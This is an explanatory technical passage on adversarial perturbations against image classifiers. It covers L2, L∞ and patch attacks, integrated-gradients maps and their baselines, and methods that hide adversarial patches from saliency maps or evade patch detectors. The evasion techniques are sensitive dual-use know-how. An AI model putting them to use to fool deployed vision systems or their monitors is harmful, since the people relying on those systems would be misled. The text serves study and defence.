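The three attacks reduce similar losses, but their perturbations look very different because each limits pixel changes in its own way. This is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where the best perturbation under each limit has an exact formula.

### The best perturbation for a linear classifier

Let g be the gradient of the margin loss with respect to the pixels. In the linear case g is the same for every image, so a perturbation δ changes the loss by exactly

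g · δ = Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

The attacker wants this sum to be as negative as possible.

Under an L2 budget, the sum equals ‖g‖₂ times ‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is lowest when δ points directly against g and uses the whole budget:

δ = −ε g / ‖g‖₂, which lowers the loss by ε‖g‖₂

Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can choose each entry separately. The best choice is to move every value by the full ε against its slope, even where the slope is very shallow:

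δᵢ = −ε · sign(gᵢ), which lowers the loss by ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|

In an unlimited patch the entries are also independent, but their only limits are 0 and 1. The best patch sets an entry to 1 if its slope gᵢ is negative and to 0 if its slope is positive. The loss falls by Σ |gᵢ|rᵢ over the patch, where rᵢ is the distance from the entry's clean value to the chosen limit.

*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) gives a general reason for the L∞ result. Minimising a linear function over a bounded box is a linear programme, and some corner of the box is always a solution. The same argument applies to the patch, whose allowed values also form a box. An L2 ball has no corners, so its solution can have entries of varying sizes.

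For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the L∞ formula gives the most damaging perturbation possible. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after a perturbation with ε = 0.25. The added pattern did not look like any difference between a 3 and a 7.

### Four pixels, three perturbations

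Suppose four pixels all have the value 0.5, and the slopes of the margin loss at those pixels are −2, 3, −0.5 and −1. The gradient's L2 length is 3.77, and the absolute values of its entries add up to 6.5. The patch contains only the first pixel.

| Limit | Best δ | Fall in margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| L2 size of at most 0.2 | (0.106, −0.159, 0.026, 0.053) | 0.75 |
| L∞ size of at most 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.65 |
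| First pixel only, any value from 0 to 1 | (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 1.00 |

The first two perturbations have the same L2 size, 0.2. The L2 solution has a larger effect because it concentrates on the second pixel, which has the steepest slope, and barely changes the third. The L∞ solution changes both pixels by the same amount.

The patch lowers the loss most, but it needs a very large change to do so. Its position also matters, since a patch on the second pixel would lower the loss by 1.5, and one on the third by only 0.25.

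### From four pixels to a photograph

These formulas explain most of what the attacks produce on real images. The Carlini-Wagner attack and L2 PGD both change each value roughly in proportion to its slope, so the whole picture gets faint, uneven noise. If the slopes of 150,528 values follow a bell curve, the largest change is about 4.5 times the root mean square change. The race car's root mean square change is 1.2 grey levels, so its largest would be five or six.

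L∞ PGD produces noise of even strength, although the direction of the change varies from value to value. Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8 grey levels, and most of the changes were +8 or −8. They saw much the same on ImageNet. *Square Attack* (2019), which presents the random search used in AutoAttack, also reports that successful L∞ perturbations usually have every value at one of the two limits.

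Against a linear classifier, a patch attack would push all three colour values of each pixel to 0 or 1, leaving only eight possible colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. PGD-patch therefore tends towards a small block of strong colour. Intermediate colours can remain where the gradient is small, because plain gradient steps may not move those values to 0 or 1 before the run ends.

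### Where real networks depart from the linear picture

If the loss were linear, a single step would work as well as many. Carlini and Wagner tested this indirectly on Inception v3 by comparing the one-step fast gradient sign method with a version that takes many small steps. The table gives the average L∞ size of successful perturbations, with the success rate in brackets.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target | Least likely class |
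|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | None (0%) |
| Many sign steps | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ version | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |

Treating the classifier as linear near the clean image works well for untargeted attacks, which need only a tiny change. All three attacks need the same change, 0.004, probably because this is one grey level, the smallest change an 8-bit image can store. For targeted attacks, the gradient at the clean image is a poor approximation, so the attack has to keep recomputing the gradient as it changes the image.

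*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examines the question more directly by counting how many of a ReLU network's linear regions a line crosses. The clean image and its sign-step version lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed more regions than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this disproves the linear explanation of adversarial examples. That conclusion seems too strong, since a curve made of many short straight pieces can still be nearly straight overall. Carlini and Wagner's finding that the target's logit rises almost linearly suggests that it often is.

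The linear picture should be least reliable for patches, whose values change the most.

### Which attack is smallest depends on the norm

To compare sizes fairly, the perturbations should achieve the same thing. Suppose the margin loss in the four-pixel example starts at 1, so that each attack has to lower it by exactly 1 to reach the boundary. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, derive the smallest L2 perturbation for a linearised network. With a starting margin loss of M, it is

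δ = −M g / ‖g‖₂²

The L∞ solution needs ε = 1/6.5, or 0.154, and the patch needs its full range.

| Perturbation | L0 size | L2 size | L∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for L2: (0.140, −0.211, 0.035, 0.070) | 4 | **0.265** | 0.211 |
| Best for L∞: (0.154, −0.154, 0.154, 0.154) | 4 | 0.308 | **0.154** |
| Patch: (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | **1** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each perturbation is the smallest by one measure. The patch comes first by L0 and last by the other two.

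The same reversal happens with full-size images. An L∞ attack that changes every value of a 224 by 224 picture by 4/255, a common budget, produces a perturbation with an L2 size of 6.1. That is more than three times the 1.875 of the race car perturbation, but the L∞ attack's largest change to any single value is probably smaller. A claim that one attack makes smaller changes than another therefore means little unless it names the norm.

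None of the three sizes reliably measures visibility. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found the changes from their L0 attack noticeable, but almost none of those from their L2 attack. One exception was a 7 altered to pass as a 6. On CIFAR-10 photographs, they could not see the changes from the L2 or L∞ attacks. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) also finds L2 size a limited guide to visibility when some perturbations are continuous and others discrete. People usually notice a patch but may take it for a sticker.

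### Rounding to 256 levels

Saving a picture as an ordinary image file erases any change smaller than half a grey level and rounds larger ones to the nearest whole level. How much of the attack survives depends on the strength of the noise. The following estimates assume a linear loss and slopes that follow a bell curve.

| Perturbation | Root mean square change, in grey levels | Share of the loss reduction left after rounding |
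|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner on Inception v3, any wrong label | 0.16 | 3% |
| Carlini-Wagner on Inception v3, random target | 0.47 | 98% |
| Race car, Carlini-Wagner or PGD | 1.2 | Practically 100% |

In the middle row, rounding erases about 70% of the individual changes but hardly weakens the attack, because the surviving changes are on the steepest slopes and rounding makes most of them larger. In the first row, almost no changes reach half a level, the size needed to survive rounding. Rounding probably weakens the attack less than that row suggests, because a few unusually steep slopes would let more of the perturbation survive.

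Even a loss of 2% can matter when κ = 0, so Carlini and Wagner repair the image after rounding. L∞ PGD avoids the problem if its budget is a whole number of grey levels, because values at +ε or −ε need no rounding. Carlini and Wagner note that rounding rarely affects a sign attack with ε = 0.1. In a patch, the rounding error of up to half a grey level is negligible compared with the changes to the pixels.

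### Compression and printing

JPEG compression alters an image more harshly than rounding does. It splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of wave patterns and stores the finer patterns coarsely. Changes of one or two grey levels in those finer patterns can easily disappear, whereas a patch of strong colour mostly survives.

Compression can therefore destroy a perturbation made without it in mind, but Pintor and colleagues showed with their repaired attack that it does not stop an attacker who plans for it. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that ordinary networks are also sensitive to changes in the coarser patterns that JPEG keeps, so an attacker can look for a perturbation there.

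Printing and photographing a picture blurs it, shifts its colours and moves it relative to the camera's pixel grid. These changes are likely to disrupt faint noise most, though it sometimes survives, and the strong colours of a patch should hold up better. But PGD-patch, unlike the method behind Brown and colleagues' printed sticker, optimises for a single position and view, so its patch could well fail when printed, even though it is easy to see.

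### Coarse and fine patterns

Any perturbation can be written as a sum of waves. Low frequencies are slow changes across the picture, such as a gradual shift in brightness, and high frequencies are differences between neighbouring pixels. The evidence is mixed on whether adversarial noise is mainly high-frequency, as many researchers assumed.

Yin and colleagues ran PGD on an ordinary network and found that the perturbations were spread fairly evenly over all frequencies. Natural photographs are mostly low-frequency, so the noise looks fine-grained by comparison. On an adversarially trained network, the perturbations shifted towards low frequencies and resembled natural images much more.

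In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured which frequencies in the perturbation most affected the network's highest logit, and found that this depends on the training data. High frequencies had the most effect on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, while low to middle frequencies had the most effect on ImageNet networks, even without adversarial training. The pattern was similar for L2 and L∞ attacks, for two network designs, and when they shrank the ImageNet pictures. Most of their experiments used ResNet-18, so the race car perturbations probably contain a good deal of coarse structure too.

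The choice of norm still has some effect on the perturbation's frequencies. An L∞ step takes the sign of the gradient, which adds high frequencies. If the gradient varies across the image as a sine wave, its signs form a square wave, with about 19% of its energy at frequencies above the original wave's. An L2 step only rescales the gradient and adds no new frequencies, as Maiya and colleagues point out.

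In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the attacks by heavily blurring adversarial images, then restoring the finer detail bit by bit and measuring accuracy at each stage. With PGD on ordinary convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet-18) trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to about 40% as detail returned and then fell to zero, so the harmful part was mainly in the middle and high frequencies. Carlini-Wagner, the fast gradient sign method and AutoAttack gave the same kind of curve. For vision transformers, the harmful part was mainly in the low and middle frequencies.

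Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out the harmful frequencies as a defence, but 40% accuracy is a weak defence, and an attacker who knows about the filter can avoid those frequencies. Maiya and colleagues also object to such experiments in general. The opposite test, removing low frequencies, can't be run fairly because it also removes most of what identifies the object.

A more direct test confines the attack to one range of frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) did this with L∞ PGD on models that process both images and text, using a budget of 8/255 and 400 samples. The success rate was 81.3% without a frequency limit, 79.0% with low frequencies only and 82.3% with high frequencies only. An attacker can apparently succeed in either range, so the frequencies the gradient happens to favour in an ordinary perturbation don't show where the network is vulnerable.

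Researchers still disagree about the role of frequency. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* finds the significant perturbations mainly in the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands. In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) consider it unsettled whether attacks should rely on particular frequencies. Their attack limits the perturbation with a norm based on Gabor functions, which are short wave patterns with a position and a direction. They report that it outperforms existing attacks on the attacked network and on unseen ones.

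### How many directions a perturbation uses

A perturbation of a 224 by 224 colour image can vary in 150,528 independent directions. Liu and colleagues show that a gradient-based attack uses far fewer in any one step. Every loss is computed from the logits, so its gradient is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients. With 1,000 classes, each step is confined to at most 1,000 dimensions.

This limit applies to a single plain gradient step. The logits' gradients change as the attack alters the image, so 50 steps together could span many more dimensions. Taking the sign of the gradient, as L∞ PGD does, also generally moves the step out of that subspace.

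Their measurements use "low-rank" in another sense. They treat each colour channel as a table of numbers and split it into patterns, each the product of one column and one row. The size of each pattern is called a singular value. For PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks on ImageNet, about 70% of the relative changes in singular values were close to zero.

Liu and colleagues also rebuilt Carlini-Wagner perturbations from the largest 20% of their singular values. The median L2 size was 2.44, compared with 2.27 for the originals. Discarding the other patterns can only shorten a perturbation, so they must have scaled the result up until it worked again. If the loss is roughly linear, this increase implies that the top fifth of the patterns held about 87% of the perturbation's squared length. The figure for random noise in a square image would be about 54%, so the perturbations are clearly more structured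 than noise, although a fifth of the patterns is still a large share.

### What the attacks do inside the network

Perturbations that look different in the pixels can have similar effects deeper in the network. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, studied this in five ImageNet networks, including ResNet-18. They took 50 photographs from each of eight classes (four kinds of road vehicle, two animals and two fruits) and attacked every photograph towards each of the other seven classes. They used Carlini-Wagner, PGD and the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), an earlier attack that, like PGD, repeats sign steps within an L∞ budget. This gave 42,000 adversarial images across the five networks.

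The patch attack used ready-made "banana" patches, pasted onto the 400 clean photographs. Unlike the patches PGD-patch produces, these were not made for a particular photograph or network.

Mikriukov and colleagues first compared the activations (the numbers each layer passes on) for clean and attacked images. The two sets became less similar with every layer. In the last layers of two networks, their cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) fell to nearly 0.2 for BIM and PGD. Carlini-Wagner changed the activations less. The patch attack changed them about as much as BIM and PGD did in the early layers, but only about as much as Carlini-Wagner did by the end.

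They then subtracted the clean activations from the attacked ones in a deep layer and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most. The table gives the percentage of available directions needed to account for 90% of the variation.

| Network | BIM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 53.1 | 53.3 | 47.4 | 19.6 |
| SqueezeNet | 53.2 | 53.3 | 53.9 | 25.8 |
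| MobileNet | 35.6 | 35.7 | 26.5 | 17.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 52.8 | 32.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 12.1 | 7.6 |

BIM and PGD give almost identical results, as expected from such similar algorithms. The patch needs the fewest directions in every network, though this may be partly because the same kind of patch appears in every picture. Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that the perturbations consist of a few meaningful directions. This fits ResNet-50 fairly well but ResNet-18 less well, because 58.3% of ResNet-18's 512 directions is about 300.

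A few directions can still matter much more than the rest. Using a different method, Mikriukov and colleagues extracted three main directions for each attack and moved the clean activations along each direction separately. Usually one or two of the three raised the model's confidence in the target class and lowered its confidence in the source class, although more slowly than the full perturbation did. Another often supported the source class instead.

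These directions depended mainly on the target. For a given source and target, at least one direction was similar across the attack methods. When the target was "taxi", many directions were also similar whether the attack started from a vehicle, an animal or a fruit. The patch attack's directions were the most distinct.

The method only allows directions without negative entries, so the similarity may be somewhat overstated. Two such directions chosen at random can easily have a cosine similarity of 0.6. This bias affects every pair, so the grouping by target is more convincing than the raw values.

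Carlini-Wagner probably has a smaller effect in this study because of where it stops. Mikriukov and colleagues found that the attack left the network's confidence in the target class below 1, and that this confidence kept rising when they extended the perturbation inside the network. In the race car experiment, the attack continues long after the label has changed, so its internal effect should be much closer to that of PGD.

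## Integrated gradients: which pixels made the network say "tiger"

Integrated gradients divides a class score among the pixels of an image. Melis and colleagues applied it to the PGD-patch image of the race car to map which pixels the network relied on for the label "tiger". The most relevant pixels lay around the licence plate, the only region the attack could change, and the researchers took this as a sign of possible manipulation. Whether such a map is good evidence depends on the image the calculation starts from and on whether the attacker expects anyone to check it.

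### Summing gradients along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from the idea that blame needs a comparison. Anyone who asks how much a pixel contributed to a score has to decide what the picture would look like without that contribution. The user therefore chooses a baseline image x′ that contains no object, usually a black picture. The method moves from the baseline to the real image x in a straight line, computes the gradient of the score F along the way and averages it. Each pixel value's attribution is its average slope times its distance from the baseline:

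attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 to 1, so with a black baseline the images on the path are darker copies of x. A program replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced images:

attributionᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the scores of the image and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It holds because each short step along the path changes the score by the sum of every pixel's slope times its movement, and these changes add up to the total difference. Users can check whether m is large enough by comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference in score. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of that difference.

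### A pixel that the plain gradient misses

Suppose an image has two pixels and the tiger score is

F(x) = 8 · min(x₁, 0.5) + 2x₂

Brightening the first pixel raises the score until the pixel's value reaches 0.5 and has no effect after that. Networks with ReLU layers can have flat stretches like this. For the image (0.9, 0.4), the score is 4 + 0.8 = 4.8.

The gradient at this image is (0, 2). Multiplying each slope by the pixel's value gives 0 for the first pixel and 0.8 for the second, even though turning the first pixel black would cut the score from 4.8 to 0.8.

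With a black baseline, the first pixel's value is 0.9α along the path and reaches 0.5 at α = 0.556. Its slope is 8 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so its average slope is 4.44 and its attribution is 0.9 × 4.44 = 4.0. The second pixel's attribution is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the two attributions add up to 4.8.

The number of steps matters here because the slope changes abruptly.

| Steps m | Attribution of the first pixel | Error in the total |
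|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.600 | 0.400 |
| 50 | 3.888 | 0.112 |
| 750 | 3.994 | 0.006 |

Sundararajan and colleagues justify their method with axioms instead of tests. The obvious test, removing the pixels with the highest attributions to see whether the score drops, is unreliable because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data, which might itself lower the score. One of their axioms, sensitivity, requires that if an image and the baseline differ in only one input and have different scores, that input gets a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient violates this axiom whenever the score is flat at the image, because it is zero there. Another axiom requires identical attributions for any two networks that give the same output for every input.

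Many paths from the baseline to the image satisfy these axioms. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to two inputs that play the same role and have equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the method still relies on assumptions, because such uniqueness results fix the type of attribution and the path in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the score is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole score to the first input, while a method that averages over the orders in which the inputs could change attributes half to each. They say that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

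### How secml draws the race car map

The SecML tutorial computes the map for the attacked image and the tiger class in 750 steps. It doesn't specify a baseline, so the library uses its default, which is zero for every pixel value (Melis, *CExplainerIntegratedGradients*). The classifier normalises the colours itself, so this baseline is a black picture. If the user normalised the image beforehand, zero would stand for the average ImageNet colour and the baseline would be greyish.

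The score is the raw tiger logit. Sundararajan and colleagues define their method for outputs between 0 and 1, such as the confidence, and recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions divide up the whole score. A logit of zero has no special meaning, and a black picture's tiger logit could be well above or below zero. The race car map therefore divides up the difference between the tiger logits of the attacked picture and a black one.

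The tiger map shows how much each pixel contributes to tiger's logit, but not to tiger's lead over race car. PGD-patch lowers the margin loss, which it can do by raising tiger's logit or lowering race car's. If a pixel on the plate adds 0.1 to tiger's logit and subtracts 0.4 from race car's, the map gives it only 0.1. Integrated gradients is linear in the score, so subtracting a race car map from the tiger map would give each pixel's contribution to the lead, which is 0.5 for this pixel.

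The tutorial then takes the absolute value of each attribution and displays the largest of the three colour channels' values for each pixel, so a pixel that counts against "tiger" looks the same as one that counts for it. A pixel whose channels have attributions of 0.3, −0.3 and 0 contributes nothing in total but appears with a strength of 0.3. The displayed numbers no longer add up to the difference in score. The plotting function also stretches the colour scale to fit each map, so every map has a most intense pixel, even one for an ordinary photograph.

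Melis has the program check completeness before this and warn if the total is off by more than 0.1. In the two-pixel example, secml's default of 50 steps would trigger the warning and 750 steps would not. The check compares absolute values, so it would miss a total with the right size but the wrong sign. It also can't detect a poor baseline, since completeness holds for every baseline.

### What a black baseline hides

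The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for any pixel value that equals the baseline. With a black baseline, a value the attack has driven to 0 gets no attribution, however much it contributed to changing the label. PGD-patch tends to push values to 0 or 1, so this is likely to affect part of the plate. A pixel disappears from the displayed map only if all three of its colour values are 0. If the eight extreme colours were equally common, one patch pixel in eight would disappear.

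Consider three pixels and a linear tiger score of −3x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃. The patch contains the first two.

| Pixel | Clean value | Attacked value | Attribution, black baseline | Attribution, clean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, in the patch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Second, in the patch | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Third, outside it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Total | | | 5.2 | 4 |

The attack raises the score from 1.2 to 5.2, and three quarters of the rise comes from turning the first pixel black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives that pixel zero attribution and gives the largest attribution to a pixel the attack didn't change.

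Using the clean photograph as the baseline solves this problem but makes the map useless as a warning. Every pixel outside the patch equals its baseline value and gets an attribution of zero, so all the attribution must fall on the patch. Anyone who has the clean photograph could also find the patch by subtracting one picture from the other. This baseline can still show which of the changed pixels contributed most to the attack.

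The race car map used a black baseline, so bright parts of the car or the background could have dominated it. The plate stood out anyway, which is a real finding, but only about this one picture.

Changing the baseline moves the blind spot to a different pixel value. With a mid-grey baseline, mid-grey pixels get no attribution, though black ones can. Averaging the maps from a black and a white baseline has much the same effect if the slopes are similar on both paths, because the average of xᵢ and xᵢ − 1 is xᵢ − 0.5, which is zero at mid-grey. Looking at the two maps separately avoids this. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2023) proposes a uniform baseline intended to carry no information. Sundararajan and colleagues also want the baseline to contain no signal, and mention random noise as an alternative to black. They warn against using an adversarial image whose score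 happens to be near zero, since its hidden pattern would show up in the attributions.

### The unattacked car and the other two attacks

Melis and colleagues show a tiger map only for the attacked picture. A licence plate has sharp edges and strong contrast, so it might also stand out in a tiger map of the clean picture. Computing that map takes one more line of code. Both maps start from the same black picture, so the difference between their totals equals the amount by which the attack raised the tiger logit.

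The plate covers 2.8% of the picture, so a map that spread its strength evenly would put 2.8% of the total there. If the plate's share rose from 10% before the attack to 60% after it, the map would be good evidence that the attack worked through the plate. A rise from 50% to 60% would be weaker evidence, because the map already put half its strength on the plate before the attack.

A defender would usually have only the attacked picture. In this case a person can see that it shows a car, so the label is obviously wrong even without a map. The map can help locate the problem. Relevant pixels away from the main object don't prove an attack, since networks also use the surroundings. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues found high attributions on the leaf in a picture of a cabbage butterfly.

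The paper has no maps for the Carlini-Wagner attack or whole-image PGD. The tutorial code could draw them, but they would probably reveal little. By the earlier estimate, the gradient of the margin loss has a length of about 9.4, so a typical slope is 9.4 / 388, or 0.024. If the slopes are similar along the whole path from black, a mid-grey value contributes about 0.5 × 0.024 = 0.012 for or against tiger's lead. The noise moves the value by about 0.0048, which changes its attribution by only about 0.0001, too little to see in a map of absolute values.

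These tiny contributions all have the same sign, so they add up to about 18 points of margin loss, while the much larger attributions of the picture itself mostly cancel out. Using the clean picture as the baseline would isolate the noise, but the attributions would be scattered over the whole picture.

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, provide some evidence from Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer by their average gradients, sums them and keeps the positive values to give a coarse heatmap. They drew a box around the hottest area for the original class and compared it with the object's true position. The error rate was 66.7% for clean images and 67.7% after a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. So the attack changed the label but barely moved the hottest area.

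### Changing the map while keeping the label

An attacker can also aim at the map itself. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, look for a small perturbation that changes the attributions as much as possible without changing the label:

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same label

I is the attribution map, scaled so that its entries add up to 1, and D measures the difference between two maps. The algorithm is essentially PGD with sign steps and a new loss. One version lowers the k most important pixels' share of the attribution, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrates the attribution in a region the attacker picks. The attack requires the gradient of a gradient, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore compute it with a smooth approximation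 of ReLU, then test the resulting image on the original network.

They attacked 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs on the SqueezeNet network, with 300 iterations per image. In one example, the network still labelled the image a trailer truck, but the highlighted region of the map moved to a cloud above the truck. The attacks worked on plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a related method, although integrated gradients was the hardest to manipulate.

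Maps also change without an attacker. For all three methods, after random noise of 8 grey levels was added, the 1,000 most important pixels overlapped with the original 1,000 by less than 30% on average. That is still far more than chance, since 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of the picture, and the overall shape of the maps changed little. The general area a map highlights is therefore more trustworthy than its individual pixels. This slightly supports the race car result, which concerns a whole region.

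Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network, not to the attribution methods, because a gradient map gives the correct slopes at each image and those slopes really do change. Subramanya and colleagues add that the perturbation may strengthen genuine evidence for the same label in another part of the picture, in which case the new map would be right.

### Hiding a patch from the map

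Subramanya and colleagues designed their experiment to rule this out. Their attacker controls a single patch, so the cause of the wrong label must be inside it, and a reliable map should highlight it. They add a second term to the usual loss for the target class t:

cross-entropy loss for t + λ · (share of the Grad-CAM heatmap inside the patch)

The rest is PGD-patch with sign steps. Each patch is 64 by 64 pixels, covers 8.2% of the image, and usually sits in a corner away from the main object. The table gives results on ImageNet with randomly chosen target classes.

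| Network | Patch | Target label achieved | Share of heatmap inside the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Ordinary | 99.98% | 76.3% |
| VGG19 | Hidden | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 100.0% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-34 | Hidden | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 71.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | Hidden | 93.6% | 5.3% |

The ordinary patches lit up strongly, like the race car's plate. The hidden ones received no more of the heatmap than their area would by chance, but hiding them made some attacks fail. The hidden patches only partly escape a second method, which covers parts of the picture and measures how far the score falls, although Subramanya and colleagues report that they do escape it. On a network trained on another data set, the patch's share fell from 80.4% to 31.6%, which is still almost four times its share of the picture's area.

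They did not test integrated gradients. Completeness limits how an attacker can manipulate this method's attributions, but the limit depends on the baseline. With the clean image as the baseline, the patch always gets the entire rise in the target's score, so the attacker cannot hide it. With a black baseline, a patch can shift the attribution to other pixels. Suppose the tiger score is (1 − x₁) · x₂, where x₁ is in the patch and x₂ is an untouched white pixel. Changing x₁ from white (1) to black (0) raises the score from 0 to 1. x₁ then gets an attribution of 0 and x₂ gets 1, so the total is correct but the map highlights a pixel the attacker did not change.

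This also weakens the claim that a good map must highlight the patch. The patch caused the change in the score, but a map with a black baseline explains the whole score, which can also depend on the rest of the picture. Some patches aren't highlighted even when the attack makes no attempt to hide them. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) tested printable patterns that make vehicles harder to recognise from above. The patterns mainly weakened the evidence for the vehicle, and only 0 to 6% of the heatmap lay inside them. An attack that aims for a particular label, like the one on the race car, has to add evidence for that label, so the map is more likely to highlight its patch.

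Attackers can also use the maps to decide where to place a patch. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) chooses a position where a Grad-CAM map shows that the network is sensitive and where the picture has enough texture to hide changes. The attack starts from the original pixels, keeps their basic colours and penalises changes that people would notice. Dutta and Zhang report targeted success rates similar to or better than those of earlier patch attacks, and their patches got past several defences that look for conspicuous regions.

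Whoever trains the network can also make the map misleading. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) describes networks trained to produce deceptive heatmaps while keeping normal accuracy. It proposes a version of Grad-CAM that contrasts the classes with one another instead of explaining a single logit, and reports that this kind of training doesn't fool this version. The race car map has the same limitation as ordinary Grad-CAM, since it explains only the tiger logit.

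### Defences that look for the patch

Several recent defences use this kind of analysis as an automatic test. They work well against ordinary patches, but only some have been tested against an attacker who knows how they work.

Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Masking*, split a network's internal activity into "concepts", patterns that recur across images of a class, and rank them by their influence on the prediction. For each new image, they take the two most influential concepts and blur the 5% of pixels where each is most active. The defence needs no information about the patch's size or position. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it restored the correct label for 94.4% to 96.0% of successfully attacked images, compared with 90.3% to 92.2% for PatchCleanser. When it blurred only 1% of pixels, it restored between 52% and 62%. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge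 that an attacker could design a patch to manipulate the concepts, but they did not test this.

Many detectors use a fixed threshold for suspicious activity, which gives an attacker a number to stay below. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) uses 20 thresholds instead. At each one, it marks the most active points in the classifier's first layer and groups neighbouring points into clusters. A small second network then classifies the image as attacked or clean based on how the clusters change from one threshold to the next. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 96.7% for one patch and 97.3% for four, compared with 97.7% and 57.8% for Themis, an earlier detector.

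Byrd Victorica and colleagues also tried patches trained to evade SpaNN. Giving evasion more weight in training weakened the patches' effect faster than it reduced SpaNN's ability to detect them. They tested this only on a network that locates people in photographs, so it doesn't establish how SpaNN would do against an informed attack on an image classifier.

The strongest test of this kind uses a robot's joint sensors, which measure where its arm is and which a patch can't alter. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, observed that patches which work across many tasks distort the model's view of the robot's arm. Their defence compares the arm's measured position with the one implied by the visual features and raises an alarm if they disagree. It then finds the patch by averaging the gradient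 of the disagreement over several noisy copies of the image.

Both the patch and the real arm are highlighted in the resulting map. Wang and colleagues can tell them apart only because they use the joint sensors to determine which region to exclude. Someone looking at the race car has no such independent measurement. On a real robot, the attack cut the number of successful trials from 19 out of 20 to 5, and the defence brought it back to 16.

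They also gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and included the disagreement in the attack's loss. Patches that evaded detection did little more harm than random noise. This is encouraging, but they tested only one type of attack on one robot model and one set of tasks. They also note that the defence would miss a patch that changes how the model sees an object without affecting the arm, which is closer to what happened to the race car.

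Detecting a patch is also easier than undoing its effect. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) identified an internal feature of a robot model that activates when a patch is in view. A simple detector caught 82% to 85% of the patched moments, with false alarms below 1%. When the patch appeared ten times per run, suppressing the feature at those moments raised π0.5's success rate from 26.0% to 32.4%, still far below the 54.4% without an attack. When it appeared three times, the success rate rose from 46.8% to 49.2% over 500 runs, a difference that could be chance. They leave other kinds of attack to future work.

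For networks that locate objects, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) finds that attacks tailored to a defence can substantially bypass most existing ones. The exceptions include PAD, which relies on a large image-segmentation model, and DIFFender, which repairs the picture with a random process. The study attributes part of their resistance to the difficulty of optimising an attack through such components. This is weak evidence that these defences are robust, because unusable or noisy gradients are among the attack failures that Pintor and colleagues list, and an attack that fixes the problem may still succeed.

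Certified defences, such as the one by Lyu and colleagues, don't search for the patch, so a patch that stays dark in every map gains no advantage.
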